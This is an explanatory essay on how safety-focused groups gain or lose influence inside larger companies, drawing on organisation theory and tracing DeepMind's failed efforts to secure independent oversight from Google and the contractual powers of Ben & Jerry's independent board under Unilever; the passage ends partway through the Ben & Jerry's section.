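# How safety-focused groups keep or lose influence inside larger companies

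## What influence without control means

Small groups with a safety or social purpose often work inside much larger companies, or depend on them for money, computers or customers. Such a group may be a research laboratory the company has bought, a charity that holds some of its shares, a safety team it employs, a coalition of its staff, or an outside body that tests its products. None of these groups runs the company, but each tries to change what it does. AI developers have entered into many such arrangements since the mid-2010s, and there are other examples at consumer-goods and oil companies.

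The *host company* is the larger organisation that contains the safety-focused group. *Influence* means causing the host company to act differently than it would have without the group. *Control* is the legal power to decide for the company, for example by choosing most of its directors. A *formal right* is a power written into a contract, a charter or a law, such as a veto or a board seat. *Leverage* is anything the group can withhold or impose that would harm the host company.

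People can have influence without any formal right, or a formal right they cannot use, as an invented example shows. A large paint manufacturer buys a laboratory of twelve chemists who have spent years removing toxic solvents from paint. The sale contract gives the laboratory's founders a veto over any paint that contains a listed solvent. Two years later the manufacturer launches one anyway. The founders object, but they cannot enforce the veto, because a clause they had skimmed allows only the laboratory to sue over it, and the laboratory is now a subsidiary whose directors the manufacturer appoints. Two junior chemists have no rights under the contract, but they are the only people who can get the manufacturer's paints through the tests that hospitals require, and hospitals buy a third of its output. They tell the head of production that they will resign if the solvent stays, and the manufacturer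 drops it. Their influence will last until the manufacturer trains someone else to do this work.

Influence is hard to measure because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The manufacturer may have been about to drop the solvent anyway for fear of a ban, in which case the chemists changed nothing. Or the founders' veto, though useless in court, may already have led cautious managers to shelve several worse paints that nobody outside the company ever heard of. Open conflicts give the clearest evidence, since the company's interest and the group's purpose then differ and an observer can see who gave way. But they also overrepresent failures, because quiet successes leave few traces.

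### The legal tools

In a corporation, the shareholders elect the directors, and the board of directors appoints and dismisses the chief executive. Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, places the management of the business under the board's direction. A group that chooses most of the directors therefore has control. A group with one of nine seats has one vote, access to the board papers and a chance to persuade the other directors. A majority shareholder can usually replace directors who displease it. Even a board with full legal power over the chief executive cannot order staff, lenders or customers to accept the result of a dismissal.

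Directors owe *fiduciary duties*, which require them to take care in their decisions and to put the interests of those they serve above their own. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company serve the company and its shareholders, so a director nominated by a safety group may not vote a certain way just because the group wants it. The constraint is tighter in a wholly owned subsidiary, whose directors must manage it in the interests of the parent and the parent's shareholders, as the Delaware Supreme Court held in 1988 in a dispute between the energy companies Anadarko and Panhandle Eastern. Directors of a charity owe their duty to its charitable purpose. Courts seldom second-guess directors who informed themselves and had no personal stake in the outcome, which protects reckless boards about as much as cautious ones.

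A company's charter can also divide its shares into classes with different voting rights. One class may carry ten votes a share, the right to elect a fixed number of directors, or a veto over a sale of the company. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, uses a special class to let a trust with no financial stake elect a majority of its directors. These rights remain in force when management changes, while a chief executive's promise may not. But anyone with enough votes to amend the charter may be able to remove them, so the amendment rules matter as much as the rights themselves.

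A *public benefit corporation* (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose with shareholders' interests. In Delaware, which has offered the form since 2013, directors must also consider the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The form lets directors sacrifice some profit for the purpose but does much less to make them do so. The people whom the purpose is meant to benefit cannot sue to enforce the balancing duty; only shareholders who own at least 2 per cent of the shares, alone or together, can do that (in a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less).

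Who can sue over other promises depends on where the promise is written. The parties to a contract can enforce it, and sometimes an outsider they meant to benefit can too. Shareholders can sue over a breach of the charter, or bring a *derivative suit*, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf because its directors will not. The state attorney general is chiefly responsible for enforcing a charity's purpose, and donors and the public can usually only write to that office. Usually no one can enforce a pledge in a blog post, though a regulator may act if the pledge deceived customers or investors. A right to sue is of little use to people who cannot afford lawyers or who work for the defendant.

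### Exit, voice and dependence

The law determines who has the power to make decisions in a company, but not whether the company gives way to people who lack that power. Four accounts from organisation research lead to different predictions about whether it will.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways members or customers can respond to an organisation's decline. They can leave, which is *exit*, or stay and object, which is *voice*. Economists had mostly trusted exit, expecting lost revenue to push managers to improve. Hirschman's counter-example was the Nigerian state railway, which kept performing badly even though shippers could switch to lorries. The shippers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, switched first, while public money offset some of the lost revenue. Easy exit can thus leave an organisation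 with little voice. But voice is also weak when exit is impossible, because managers need not fear the person who objects. *Loyalty* delays departure and so gives voice time to work.

Hirschman's argument implies that a safety group's objections carry most weight while the host company believes that members might leave and that their leaving would hurt the company. Once the most committed members have left, those who remain have less to bargain with. Hirschman also described what may happen to people who never leave, using the example of officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside the Johnson administration. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official dissenters, heard them out, and could predict both what they would say and that they would stay on.

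The political scientist Scott Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* turns this into a game in which exit is costly and an organisation's leaders can prevent it by changing policy. In an invented example, a team values either a change of policy or escape from the old one at $5 million, but resigning would cost its members $3 million. They are therefore $2 million better off leaving than staying under the old policy. The company would lose $10 million if they left, and the full change would cost it $4 million. If leaders set policy alone, they need to offer only enough to make staying worth $2 million, which is about two-fifths of the change and costs $1.6 million. They keep the rest of the gain from avoiding the resignations. Voice, in Gehlbach's model, is the capacity to take part in setting the policy. It is costly to build, but it wins members a share of that gain, so the team might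 get the whole change. If resigning cost $6 million instead, the team would have no credible threat to leave, because its members would be better off staying under the old policy.

Hirschman's account assumes that somebody's departure would hurt the organisation. *The External Control of Organizations*, by Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik (1978), examines whose departure hurts and how much. It is the founding text of *resource dependence* theory. An organisation needs money, materials, skills, permits and approval from outside, and in their account it yields to those who supply what it cannot easily replace. The idea builds on the work of the sociologist Richard Emerson, who held that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence grows with how much B wants what A controls, and shrinks as B finds the same thing elsewhere. The lecture notes *Resource Dependence Theory Part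 I, Emerson's Theory of Power* list Pfeffer and Salancik's three determinants of dependence: how important the resource is to the organisation, how much discretion the supplier has over its allocation and use, and how few alternatives there are.

The two chemists score high on all three. The founders score low because the manufacturer had already bought what it needed from them. A laboratory also depends on its parent, and one that needs the parent's money every month can withhold little.

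A host company that depends on a safety group can look for a second supplier, or keep the group while avoiding its demands. A companion lecture, *Resource Dependence Theory Part II, Managing*, covers Pfeffer and Salancik's list of avoidance tactics, most of which involve guile: restricting information, citing one supplier's demands as a reason to refuse another's, and controlling the definition of what would satisfy a demand. A company uses the last of these when it sets the pass mark for its own safety review. Scott and Davis, in their textbook on organisations, quote Pfeffer and Salancik's view that large organisations can better resist immediate pressure for change and have more time to adapt to threats. On this account, a small group's leverage should shrink unless the group keeps supplying something new.

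The theory's weakness is that it can explain any outcome afterwards, because an analyst can infer whether the company was dependent from whether it yielded. Pfeffer himself worried in 2003 that resource dependence had become little more than an appealing metaphor, and *More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013) takes up that charge in its review of the field. In any single case, an analyst can avoid the circularity by identifying the resource, and the possible substitutes for it, as they stood before the conflict.

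### Co-optation and decoupling

A host company can also respond to a troublesome group with *co-optation*, which means taking critics or rivals into an organisation so that they no longer threaten it. Doing so may also change the organisation's policy. The sociologist Philip Selznick named the practice in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949).

Selznick's case was the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that Congress created in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity, make fertiliser and develop a poor river basin. The agency had powerful opponents, and it adopted a doctrine of working through local "grass roots" institutions. In agriculture these were the state colleges and their advisory services for farmers, which had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation and to the better-off farmers. TVA handed them much of its farm programme and hired its agricultural staff from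 their circle. In return it gained allies who could defend it in the region and in Washington. But the agriculturalists inside TVA later fought its plan to keep a protective belt of public land around the reservoirs, and they drew the agency into opposing the Farm Security Administration, another New Deal body, which helped poor tenant farmers.

The colleges gained real power because they were already powerful when they came in. Selznick called this *informal* co-optation, in which an organisation quietly shares decisions with people strong enough to harm it. In *formal* co-optation, it gives people visible positions to win their consent or borrow their good name, and they share the responsibility and blame rather than the decisions. The county associations of farmers who tested TVA fertiliser were closer to the formal kind. So a safety group that enters with only its reputation should expect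 a title and little say, whereas one with allies, money or scarce skills may shift policy. That shift may not serve the public interest, and the colleges' influence at TVA hurt the poorest farmers.

Later historians have disputed how gently this happened. *Power Plays*, a reanalysis from SUNY Press, traces TVA from a First World War munitions plant to the largest electric utility in the United States. It emphasizes New Deal conflicts, policy networks and "ruthless domination". If that is right, co-optation is better understood as the settlement after a fight than as a painless way to avoid one, and an analyst should look for who won.

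Selznick's insiders at least influenced the agency's decisions. John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, described units that may never do that. They separated an organisation's formal structure (its departments, positions, programmes and stated goals) from its day-to-day work. They argued that organisations often build formal structure because law, professional opinion and the public expect it, rather than to coordinate work, as conventional theory held. Safety departments are one of their examples. A firm without safety rules and a safety programme invites charges of negligence, so it needs them whether or not anyone enforces them. Econometric forecasts are another example, because they reassure investors "though no one may read, understand, or believe them".

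A firm has a problem when following its formal structure would interfere with the work. It could drop the structure and lose legitimacy, or follow it and lose efficiency. It could also admit the mismatch, or promise reform, which concedes that its present arrangements are deficient. Meyer and Rowan considered each of these a partial solution at best. The stable solution is *decoupling*, in which the organisation keeps the formal structure for show but ignores it in daily decisions. Goals become vague, professionals work out of managers' sight, and data on results disappear. Their example of a goal that nobody can fail to meet is "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients."

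Staff in a decoupled organisation may still be sincerely committed, and Meyer and Rowan thought that they often fix problems informally, out of public view. Inspection threatens such an organisation because it compares the formal structure with the actual work. Outsiders often help to avoid it. Accrediting bodies, trustees and government agencies accept credentials and categories without checking them, since checking is expensive and may embarrass them too. When outsiders do insist on evaluation, they may be competing for authority. Meyer and Rowan noted that the American federal government evaluated social programmes run by states and cities, but usually not those under its own complete jurisdiction.

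Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts that a safety team will survive, keep its place on the organisation chart and have little effect on decisions, especially where nobody can easily judge the product. A school leaver, for example, is much harder to assess than a car, which a buyer can inspect. They placed schools, research units and government bureaucracies towards the end of the scale where ceremony counts most. They also warned that an organisation's place on the scale can change as people redefine what it produces and how to judge it. A safety team may therefore gain more influence by getting outsiders to agree on a measurable standard than by expanding its department.

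Eva Boxenbaum's *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* treats decoupling as one of the main claims in the research that followed from this article. In a well-known 2001 test, James Westphal and Edward Zajac studied American companies that announced share buybacks and then did not carry them out. They found this was more likely where top executives had more power over the board. This connects decoupling to the legal tools, because a formal policy is easier to ignore when the people who should check on it answer in practice to the people who ignore it.

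### Four questions for every case

Four questions make it possible to compare a sale contract with a staff petition, or a board seat with a testing agreement.

1. *What did the group hold?* The answer covers formal rights and informal assets alike, in the exact words of the contract or charter where those are public.
2. *Who could enforce it?* A veto that only the host company's own appointees can defend belongs in a different class from one that an outsider can take to court.
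3. *What did the host company need from the group?* Skills, a licence, a respected name and the goodwill of other staff all count, along with how quickly the company could have replaced them.
4. *What happened at the first serious conflict?* Before it, a working veto and a decorative one look much the same, because nobody has had to pay for either. The conflict has to be serious in the sense that giving way would cost the host company money, speed or control.

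## DeepMind's attempts to bind Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an AI laboratory, in London in 2010. They wanted to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system that could handle any intellectual task a person can, and they expected it to be dangerous. Hassabis had bonded with Legg over a safety lecture in which Legg predicted that AI would be cleverer than people by about 2030, would have its own aims, and might threaten humans. Google bought the laboratory in January 2014. Over the next seven years the founders tried repeatedly to put legal limits on what Google could do with their work, but none of the limits held.

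Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (March 2026) gives the fullest account of the negotiation and is the source of nearly all the sums and draft terms. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, and also drew on Suleyman, by then estranged from Hassabis, and on rivals such as Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. Because the book relies mainly on Hassabis, it may flatter his motives. But Mallaby told the law professor Jack Goldsmith, in *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*, that he learned of the central episode through leaks rather than from Hassabis, and that Hassabis's general counsel then tried to tell him he could not publish it. Press reports from 2017, 2019 and 2021 independently support parts of the story.

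### The 2014 sale

DeepMind sold itself because it was short of money. Peter Thiel, who had invested in 2010, had stopped putting in more by late 2012, according to *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong that summarizes and critiques Mallaby's book. Hassabis disliked spending time on fundraising. Facebook offered more than Google did, but after talking with Mark Zuckerberg, Hassabis thought Zuckerberg did not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Elon Musk, already an investor, also tried to buy the company. Google bought DeepMind for a reported £400 million.

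At the founders' request, Google agreed to keep DeepMind's technology out of weapons and surveillance, and to set up an ethics and safety board separate from its own corporate leadership. The two sides also reportedly signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, in the year before the acquisition. It became public only in 2019, when *1843*, a magazine of The Economist, reported on it. 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google* summarises that report. A person familiar with the deal told *1843* that the agreement stopped Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own. An ethics board would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind ever built. All three founders were rumoured to be on that board.

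Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* that Google's offer was not the best financially, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral board to oversee the laboratory, though he said he had not been privy to the details of the negotiations. *Book review*, however, says DeepMind chose Google mainly because Google could credibly promise enough computing power, while Musk might have struggled to raise the money for it.

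Both explanations can be true. The founders turned down a higher bid, so they must have wanted something from Google besides cash. But a seller who badly needs the buyer's computers has little leverage to negotiate the wording of a safety board's powers or who will enforce them.

The agreement's main weakness was enforcement. Once the sale closed, Google controlled DeepMind, the company that would have had to sue Google for a breach. The board's power also reportedly covered only AGI, which did not exist, so Google was free to use everything short of it. Someone would also have had to decide whether a system counted as AGI, just when Google had the most to gain or lose from the answer.

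Hassabis seems to have had less faith in the agreement than the source for the 2019 report, who considered it solid legal backing for DeepMind rather than a cosmetic concession. Mallaby told Goldsmith that Google "kind of reneged" on the oversight it had promised at the sale. By 2019 Hassabis had spent three years fighting for an independent board, which he is unlikely to have done if the 2014 contract had already given him one that worked.

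### One meeting at SpaceX

The promised safety board met only once, in August 2015, at the headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, attended and heard DeepMind's plans. That December, Musk and others announced OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory that would compete with DeepMind, and Hoffman was one of its backers. *Book review* quotes Mallaby's description of Hassabis's anger that the two men had come as invited guests and then used what they heard "to double-cross him".

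Hassabis had hoped that the best researchers would work on AGI in a single team, with no competitor to race against. Inviting Musk made some sense on that view, because he was rich, worried publicly about AI, and was still bitter that DeepMind had rejected his bid. Bringing him onto the board was an attempt at co-optation, as at the Tennessee Valley Authority, but here the outsiders could gain more by leaving. The founders had chosen people with the knowledge and money to judge an AGI project, which also equipped them to start one. Duties of loyalty limit a company director's freedom to do that, but a guest at an advisory meeting is usually bound only by what he has signed.

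DeepMind gave the public a more favorable account. In January 2016, at a press conference on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, the Guardian asked Hassabis about the ethics board. He said that DeepMind had convened the board, that it was "progressing very well", and that its purpose for the moment was to educate its members. If he meant the board that had gathered at SpaceX, it had already held its last meeting. A year later the Guardian asked again and got no comment. DeepMind had never said who sat on the board or what it discussed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the silence, arguing that a body concerned with long-term questions should be done well rather than quickly. That was a fair point about a board still being set up, but the secrecy also kept outsiders from learning that the main safeguard in the sale had stopped working within two years.

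### Project Mario

Hassabis next tried to change who governed DeepMind. Google had reorganised in 2015 under a new parent company, Alphabet, and the founders saw a chance to make DeepMind more independent than a department of Google. Their secret campaign, called Project Mario, ran from 2016 to 2019. Suleyman had been the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board, according to *Book review*.

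The proposed board would have three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Decisions would need five of the nine votes, so either company would need two independents to win a dispute. Alphabet would lose control of a laboratory it had paid for, without DeepMind's founders gaining control. The independents would decide most serious conflicts, so the outcomes would depend on who had picked them. In 2016 the two sides got as far as a term sheet, which lists the main points of a deal before lawyers draft the contracts and usually doesn't bind anyone to complete it.

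Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive in 2015, objected that AI was central to Google. This was a reasonable objection from his position. A search and advertising company can let a distant research laboratory govern itself if it accepts losing some money and perhaps some discoveries, but this is harder when its next products depend on the laboratory's work and three outsiders might hold the deciding votes on how the company uses that work.

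According to Mallaby, the founders then planned to take DeepMind out of Google with $5 billion of outside money, and Hoffman, who had earlier supported OpenAI, pledged $1 billion of it. The independent DeepMind would be a "global interest company". No legal form has that name, but the name resembles the British "community interest company", a form for social enterprises whose assets are legally locked to their stated purpose. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the founders had considered, among other ideas, a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single corporation should control technology this powerful.

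A second term sheet followed in 2018, with $15 billion of funding over ten years, three times the $5 billion from outside investors in the plan to leave. The terms never became a contract, and the effort faded after 2019. At the end of that year, Pichai became chief executive of Alphabet as well as Google, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders who had bought DeepMind, gave up their executive posts.

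Google called off the talks over DeepMind's autonomy, and Hassabis told his staff on a video call in April 2021 that they had ended. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) excerpts the Wall Street Journal story that broke the news a month later. Hassabis said an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Under the 2016 proposal, Alphabet would have held three of nine seats.

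### Brin's objection and the health panel

During these years, Brin argued against giving independent outsiders authority over the laboratory. The SpaceX meeting gave his position some support. Outsiders can have interests of their own, which they may hide when they join or develop later. They also do not bear the consequences when a decision turns out badly for the company. Google's outside advisory council on AI, set up in 2019, lasted little more than a week.

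DeepMind also tried using outside reviewers in its health division, which worked with hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). In 2016 the division appointed a review panel that included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, and Donal O'Donoghue, who had formerly overseen kidney care for the NHS. The panel first met that June and planned to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement. Suleyman told the press that DeepMind would not pay the reviewers or put them under contract, and that they would be free to speak publicly about its work.

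These were strong safeguards against pressure on individual reviewers, because nobody could threaten their fees or silence them with a confidentiality clause. But without a contract, the reviewers also had nothing to enforce. In 2018 Google moved DeepMind's health work into its new health division, which raised fears about the privacy of patients' data, and the panel closed. The panel had been created to oversee a single unit, so the company could end its work by moving that unit.

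The panel's members did not go off to found a rival, so its history does not support Brin's objection. Its weakness was instead that the reviewers could criticise, which can harm a company that wants hospitals to trust it with their records, but had no vote on the transfer that ended their oversight. An independent body needs some say over its own abolition, or at least over any reorganisation that would remove what it oversees, and the nine-member board would have needed the same protection.

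### Why the threat to leave was weak

DeepMind's founders had scarce skills, a famous name, at least one very rich backer and a plan. According to resource dependence theory, Google should have given way at least in part. Google offered terms twice but made no lasting concessions.

Part of the reason is that leaving would have been slow and uncertain. The founders were Google employees, and their terms of employment made it hard to leave with a team and start a new company. Google owned the intellectual property, so a new company would have had to rebuild years of software, and would have risked a lawsuit if the result was too similar. The founders could have tried to enforce the 2014 promises in court, but they were reluctant to sue the company that paid for their computers over a contract about a technology nobody had yet built.

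Secrecy further weakened the founders' position. Google faced no public criticism for refusing, because almost nobody knew about the request. Staff could not rally behind Project Mario, and journalists and regulators could not ask about it. When the Journal's report appeared in May 2021, the talks had already ended. Secrecy probably kept relations civil and the talks going for longer, but it left the founders with a private threat to resign as nearly their only leverage, and Google could judge for itself how likely they were to carry it out.

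A calculation with invented figures shows how much this mattered. Suppose DeepMind is worth $10 billion to Google, with $4 billion in code, patents and machines that Google keeps whatever happens and $6 billion in people who might leave. Suppose too that an independent board would cost Google $5 billion, because it might forbid some of the most profitable uses. If Google refuses the board and believes there is a 30 per cent chance that the team will leave, its expected loss is 30 per cent of $6 billion, or $1.8 billion, which is much less than the cost of agreeing. The founders would have to convince Google that the team was more than about 83 per cent likely to leave before agreeing became cheaper.

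If AI becomes three times as valuable, the expected loss from refusing rises to $5.4 billion, but the cost of the board rises to $15 billion. The required probability is still 83 per cent, and Google has more to lose by giving way than it had before. This is why DeepMind's growing value did so little for its case. Google had more reason to keep DeepMind's people, but also more reason to keep control over what they made. In practice the second effect may well have been larger, since a laboratory is more costly to set free once the company uses its work. By 2019 DeepMind's software was already helping to manage energy use in Google's data centres and screen brightness on Android phones.

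The founders could have changed the result by making departure more likely, which the $5 billion plan was an attempt to do. They could also have asked for the board in 2014, when it was easiest for Google to grant. Google was buying a laboratory with no products, several companies wanted it, and the founders had not yet signed. They used this position, the strongest they had, to obtain promises that left the hard questions of membership and enforcement for later.

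Google had reason to offer something, and the five years of talks fit Gehlbach's account of leaders who concede only enough to prevent exit. Each new term sheet gave the founders a reason to stay longer, and while they stayed, DeepMind's work became more entangled with Google's. Google may still have negotiated in good faith, since divided or busy executives would have caused the same delay.

### A seat at the table

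Hassabis came to think he had been asking for the wrong thing. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alexander Turner (2026) quotes the passage from Mallaby's book in which Hassabis explains this, and disagrees with him. Turner was a research scientist on DeepMind's safety team who resigned in 2026 over a military contract.

Hassabis said he had wanted the negotiations with Google to make safety "trustless", meaning that it would hold even if the parties did not trust each other, but he found this very difficult to achieve. He now believed that a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the ...". He thought a safety charter would fail too, because people who draw firm lines years in advance will probably draw them in the wrong places. So he put his energy into "leaning into Google", reasoning that an insider who shares successes with his colleagues earns their trust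 and can help to decide safety questions when they come up. He described the change as growing up, from idealist to realist.

Some of the evidence supports him. The one board that met in 2015 helped create a competitor, and the health panel did not survive a reorganisation. His point about charters is also persuasive, since nobody in 2014 could have listed the uses of AI that would matter in 2026.

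But the DeepMind case is poor evidence that boards with real power fail, because Google never let DeepMind have one. The SpaceX board was advisory, and the nine-member board never got beyond a written plan. Turner also observes that Hassabis adopted this philosophy after Pichai had turned down the structure Hassabis first wanted. That does not make the philosophy wrong, but a person who cannot get formal rights has a motive to conclude that they are overrated.

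Turner's main reply is that, in the crunch, a person at the table faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency and worse incentives, such as shares in the company, friendships with colleagues and a self-image tied to the employer. Mallaby, also unconvinced, told Goldsmith that Hassabis's position amounts to asking people to trust that he is a good person, which Mallaby called "a sort of flimsy scaffolding of reassurance for an alarmed world". But he also said that if Hassabis left to become a professor, the race between companies would carry on without him and the world would be no safer.

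### What the seat produced

Alarmed by ChatGPT's success in late 2022, Google declared an internal "code red". In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and announced that Hassabis would lead the development of its "most capable and responsible general AI systems". Google now needed DeepMind more than at any time since the purchase. Hassabis gained a bigger job, but no new formal right to stop anything. The years that followed are therefore a good test of whether influence through trust works.

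The known successes are few. Mallaby told Goldsmith that, to his knowledge, Hassabis had done two important things about safety. One was Project Mario, which failed. The other came in 2023, when he suggested to Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that Britain host international talks on AI safety and invite China. Britain held such a summit that November, and Chinese officials came. Mallaby learned from Sunak's advisers that the idea was Hassabis's, because Hassabis never mentioned it. The suggestion may have been a real achievement, but it influenced the British government, and neither example is a Google decision that Hassabis changed after 2023.

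In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, after its proposal had succeeded. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but Turner quotes a Bloomberg report that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. So someone inside Google could still stop a weapons project. This is the best candidate for an example of Hassabis's personal influence, but nothing in the report connects him to the decision, and it could equally count as evidence for formal review.

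Several decisions went the other way:

- In February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the post in which Google dropped the bans on weapons and surveillance from its public AI principles of 2018.
- Google has released *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. By Hassabis's own analysis, Mallaby says, these are dangerous because nobody can control them once they are out.
- In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

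The Pentagon contract is the most telling, because it concerns the use that the founders had tried to rule out in 2014. It states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and Turner considers the wording non-binding and weaker than OpenAI's equivalent. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that other large companies signed similar agreements, except Anthropic. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused, so Google had reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

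Turner had tried to work through Hassabis. On 1 April 2026 he sent him a 25-page proposal for contract language and an internal review body, and Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. By Turner's account, they referred him to their subordinates, who said he would hear nothing for months, and Google signed the contract before anyone had finished the evaluation. Turner does not quote private messages without permission and admits that readers cannot verify his descriptions of them. Even if his account is accurate, it shows only that Hassabis did not take up this proposal. Hassabis may have argued with Pichai in private, which is how he prefers to work.

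That preference makes his record hard to judge. Mallaby argues in partial defence that someone who pursues safety in secret will have successes nobody hears about. Without Hassabis, Google might have signed sooner or on even worse terms. Turner accepts that this is possible but replies that the terms were already close to the worst he could imagine. If the restrictions do not bind Google, they could hardly have been much weaker without Hassabis. He might still have won delays or kept Google out of particular projects.

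He may also not have wanted to stop these decisions. When an interviewer asked whether he had compromised on the 2014 military promise, he said no. He said that the world had become more dangerous, that democratic values might not prevail, and that AI companies needed to work with governments. He maintained that Google's principles had not changed and had always required the benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner points out that the 2018 principles named specific things Google would not do, and that the 2025 version removed them.

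If Hassabis sincerely changed his mind, the Pentagon contract does not show whether he can influence Google, because he was not opposing it. It is still evidence against relying on personal influence as a safeguard. The 2014 promise was supposed to bind Google even if its managers later changed their minds. Once it depended on Hassabis's judgement, it could change when his judgement did, and he had spent twelve years among colleagues with commercial reasons to see the matter differently. The colleges Selznick studied changed the Tennessee Valley Authority from within, whereas Google seems to have at least partly changed Hassabis.

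In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and became chairman, as he and Pichai told employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis wrote that he wanted time to focus on the big picture. Google did not replace him as chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations, which he runs from California as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was passing from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, and one said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that Hassabis's role had expanded and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research.

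The change came after a bad year commercially. Gemini 3.5 Pro, the company's next large model, had missed three release dates, and prominent researchers had left for competitors. One engineer thought these problems might have sped up the shift of power. If so, Hassabis's influence depended on how well the laboratory was doing against competitors. A seat on the nine-member board would not have depended on when Gemini shipped, and the next head of DeepMind could have inherited it. Kavukcuoglu has to build his own standing with Pichai, and he has no formal right to rely on if they disagree about safety.

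## Ben & Jerry's independent board under Unilever and Magnum

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978, and the ice-cream company became known for its political campaigns as well as its flavours. When Unilever, the Anglo-Dutch consumer-goods group, bought it in 2000, the sellers obtained a board that the parent did not appoint, with powers written into a detailed contract. DeepMind's founders never got such a board from Google. The Ben & Jerry's board had real influence for about two decades. In the winter of 2025–26, it lost all its independent members in about six weeks, after a new parent changed the rules on who could serve.

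### The contract of 2000

Neither founder favoured the sale, according to The Seattle Times' *$326 million persuades Ben & Jerry's to sell out* (2000), but the company was publicly traded and shareholders were pressing for a deal. Unilever offered $43.60 a share, nearly 25 per cent above the last closing price. Unilever (2000) put the total at $326 million, about 24 times Ben & Jerry's 1999 operating income. Unilever still needed the Ben & Jerry's board to recommend the offer, which gave the directors some bargaining power over the terms.

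The full merger agreement is public because Cohen filed it in court with his *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022). It fixed the board at eleven seats. Seven went to independent directors, called Class I directors in the contract. Meadowbrook Lane, an investment firm, chose two more, Unilever chose one, and the chief executive held the last. Directors served one-year terms, but each class picked its own candidates, and Conopco, the Unilever subsidiary that owned the shares, had to elect them. Conopco also had to remove a director if most of that director's class asked in writing. Otherwise, it promised not to remove anyone except its own nominee or a departing chief executive. The independent directors could therefore choose their own successors indefinitely.

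The table shows how the contract divided the company's affairs, and which people it allowed to sue besides the companies that signed it.

| Subject | Who decided | Who else could sue |
|---|---|---|
| Removing directors | A majority of the director's own class | Anyone on the board just before the breach |
| Appointing directors | Each class, for its own seats | The same people, or a rejected nominee |
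| Social mission | The board had "primary responsibility" | Nobody |
| Brand integrity | The board, which could block some of the chief executive's decisions | Nobody |
| Hiring and firing the chief executive | Conopco, after consulting a committee of directors in good faith | Nobody |
| Annual donations | A formula set the total and the board allocated it | Nobody |
| Finance, operations and everything else | Conopco | Nobody |

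The contract gave two directors, Henry Morgan and Jeffrey Furman, the right to sue Unilever at Unilever's expense, but only over promises about staff pay and benefits, jobs, Ben & Jerry's presence in Vermont, and a fund for socially minded suppliers. They had to act together, and the contract named no successors. Food Online (2000) described the right more broadly, reporting that two directors could sue if Unilever broke the agreement.

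Only Ben & Jerry's itself, which Unilever owned, could sue Unilever over the social mission and the brand. The contract did not specify who would decide whether the company should sue its owner once the merger was complete. Before then, in the short period after Unilever bought the shares, most of the independent directors had to approve any use or waiver of the company's rights, so the lawyers had evidently seen the problem.

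### What the board could block

The directors describe their record in Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief they filed jointly with the Foundation, the company's charity, in a later lawsuit. They say they prevented the closure of a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified crops. The brief is partisan, and it does not establish how hard Unilever had pushed for the opposite in each case.

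But the contract equipped the board to do these kinds of things. A majority of the directors could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing material or licensing the trademark if they reasonably judged that the action would damage the brand's essential character. They seldom needed a court for this, because a chief executive who knows the board can refuse a new recipe will usually ask it first.

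The donations also worked without much enforcement, because a formula set the amount. The contract set a base of $1.1 million a year, which rose with producer prices and the volume of ice cream sold. If prices had risen by half and volume had doubled, the payment would have been $3.3 million. The Foundation says it received more than $68 million over 24 years, or about $2.8 million a year.

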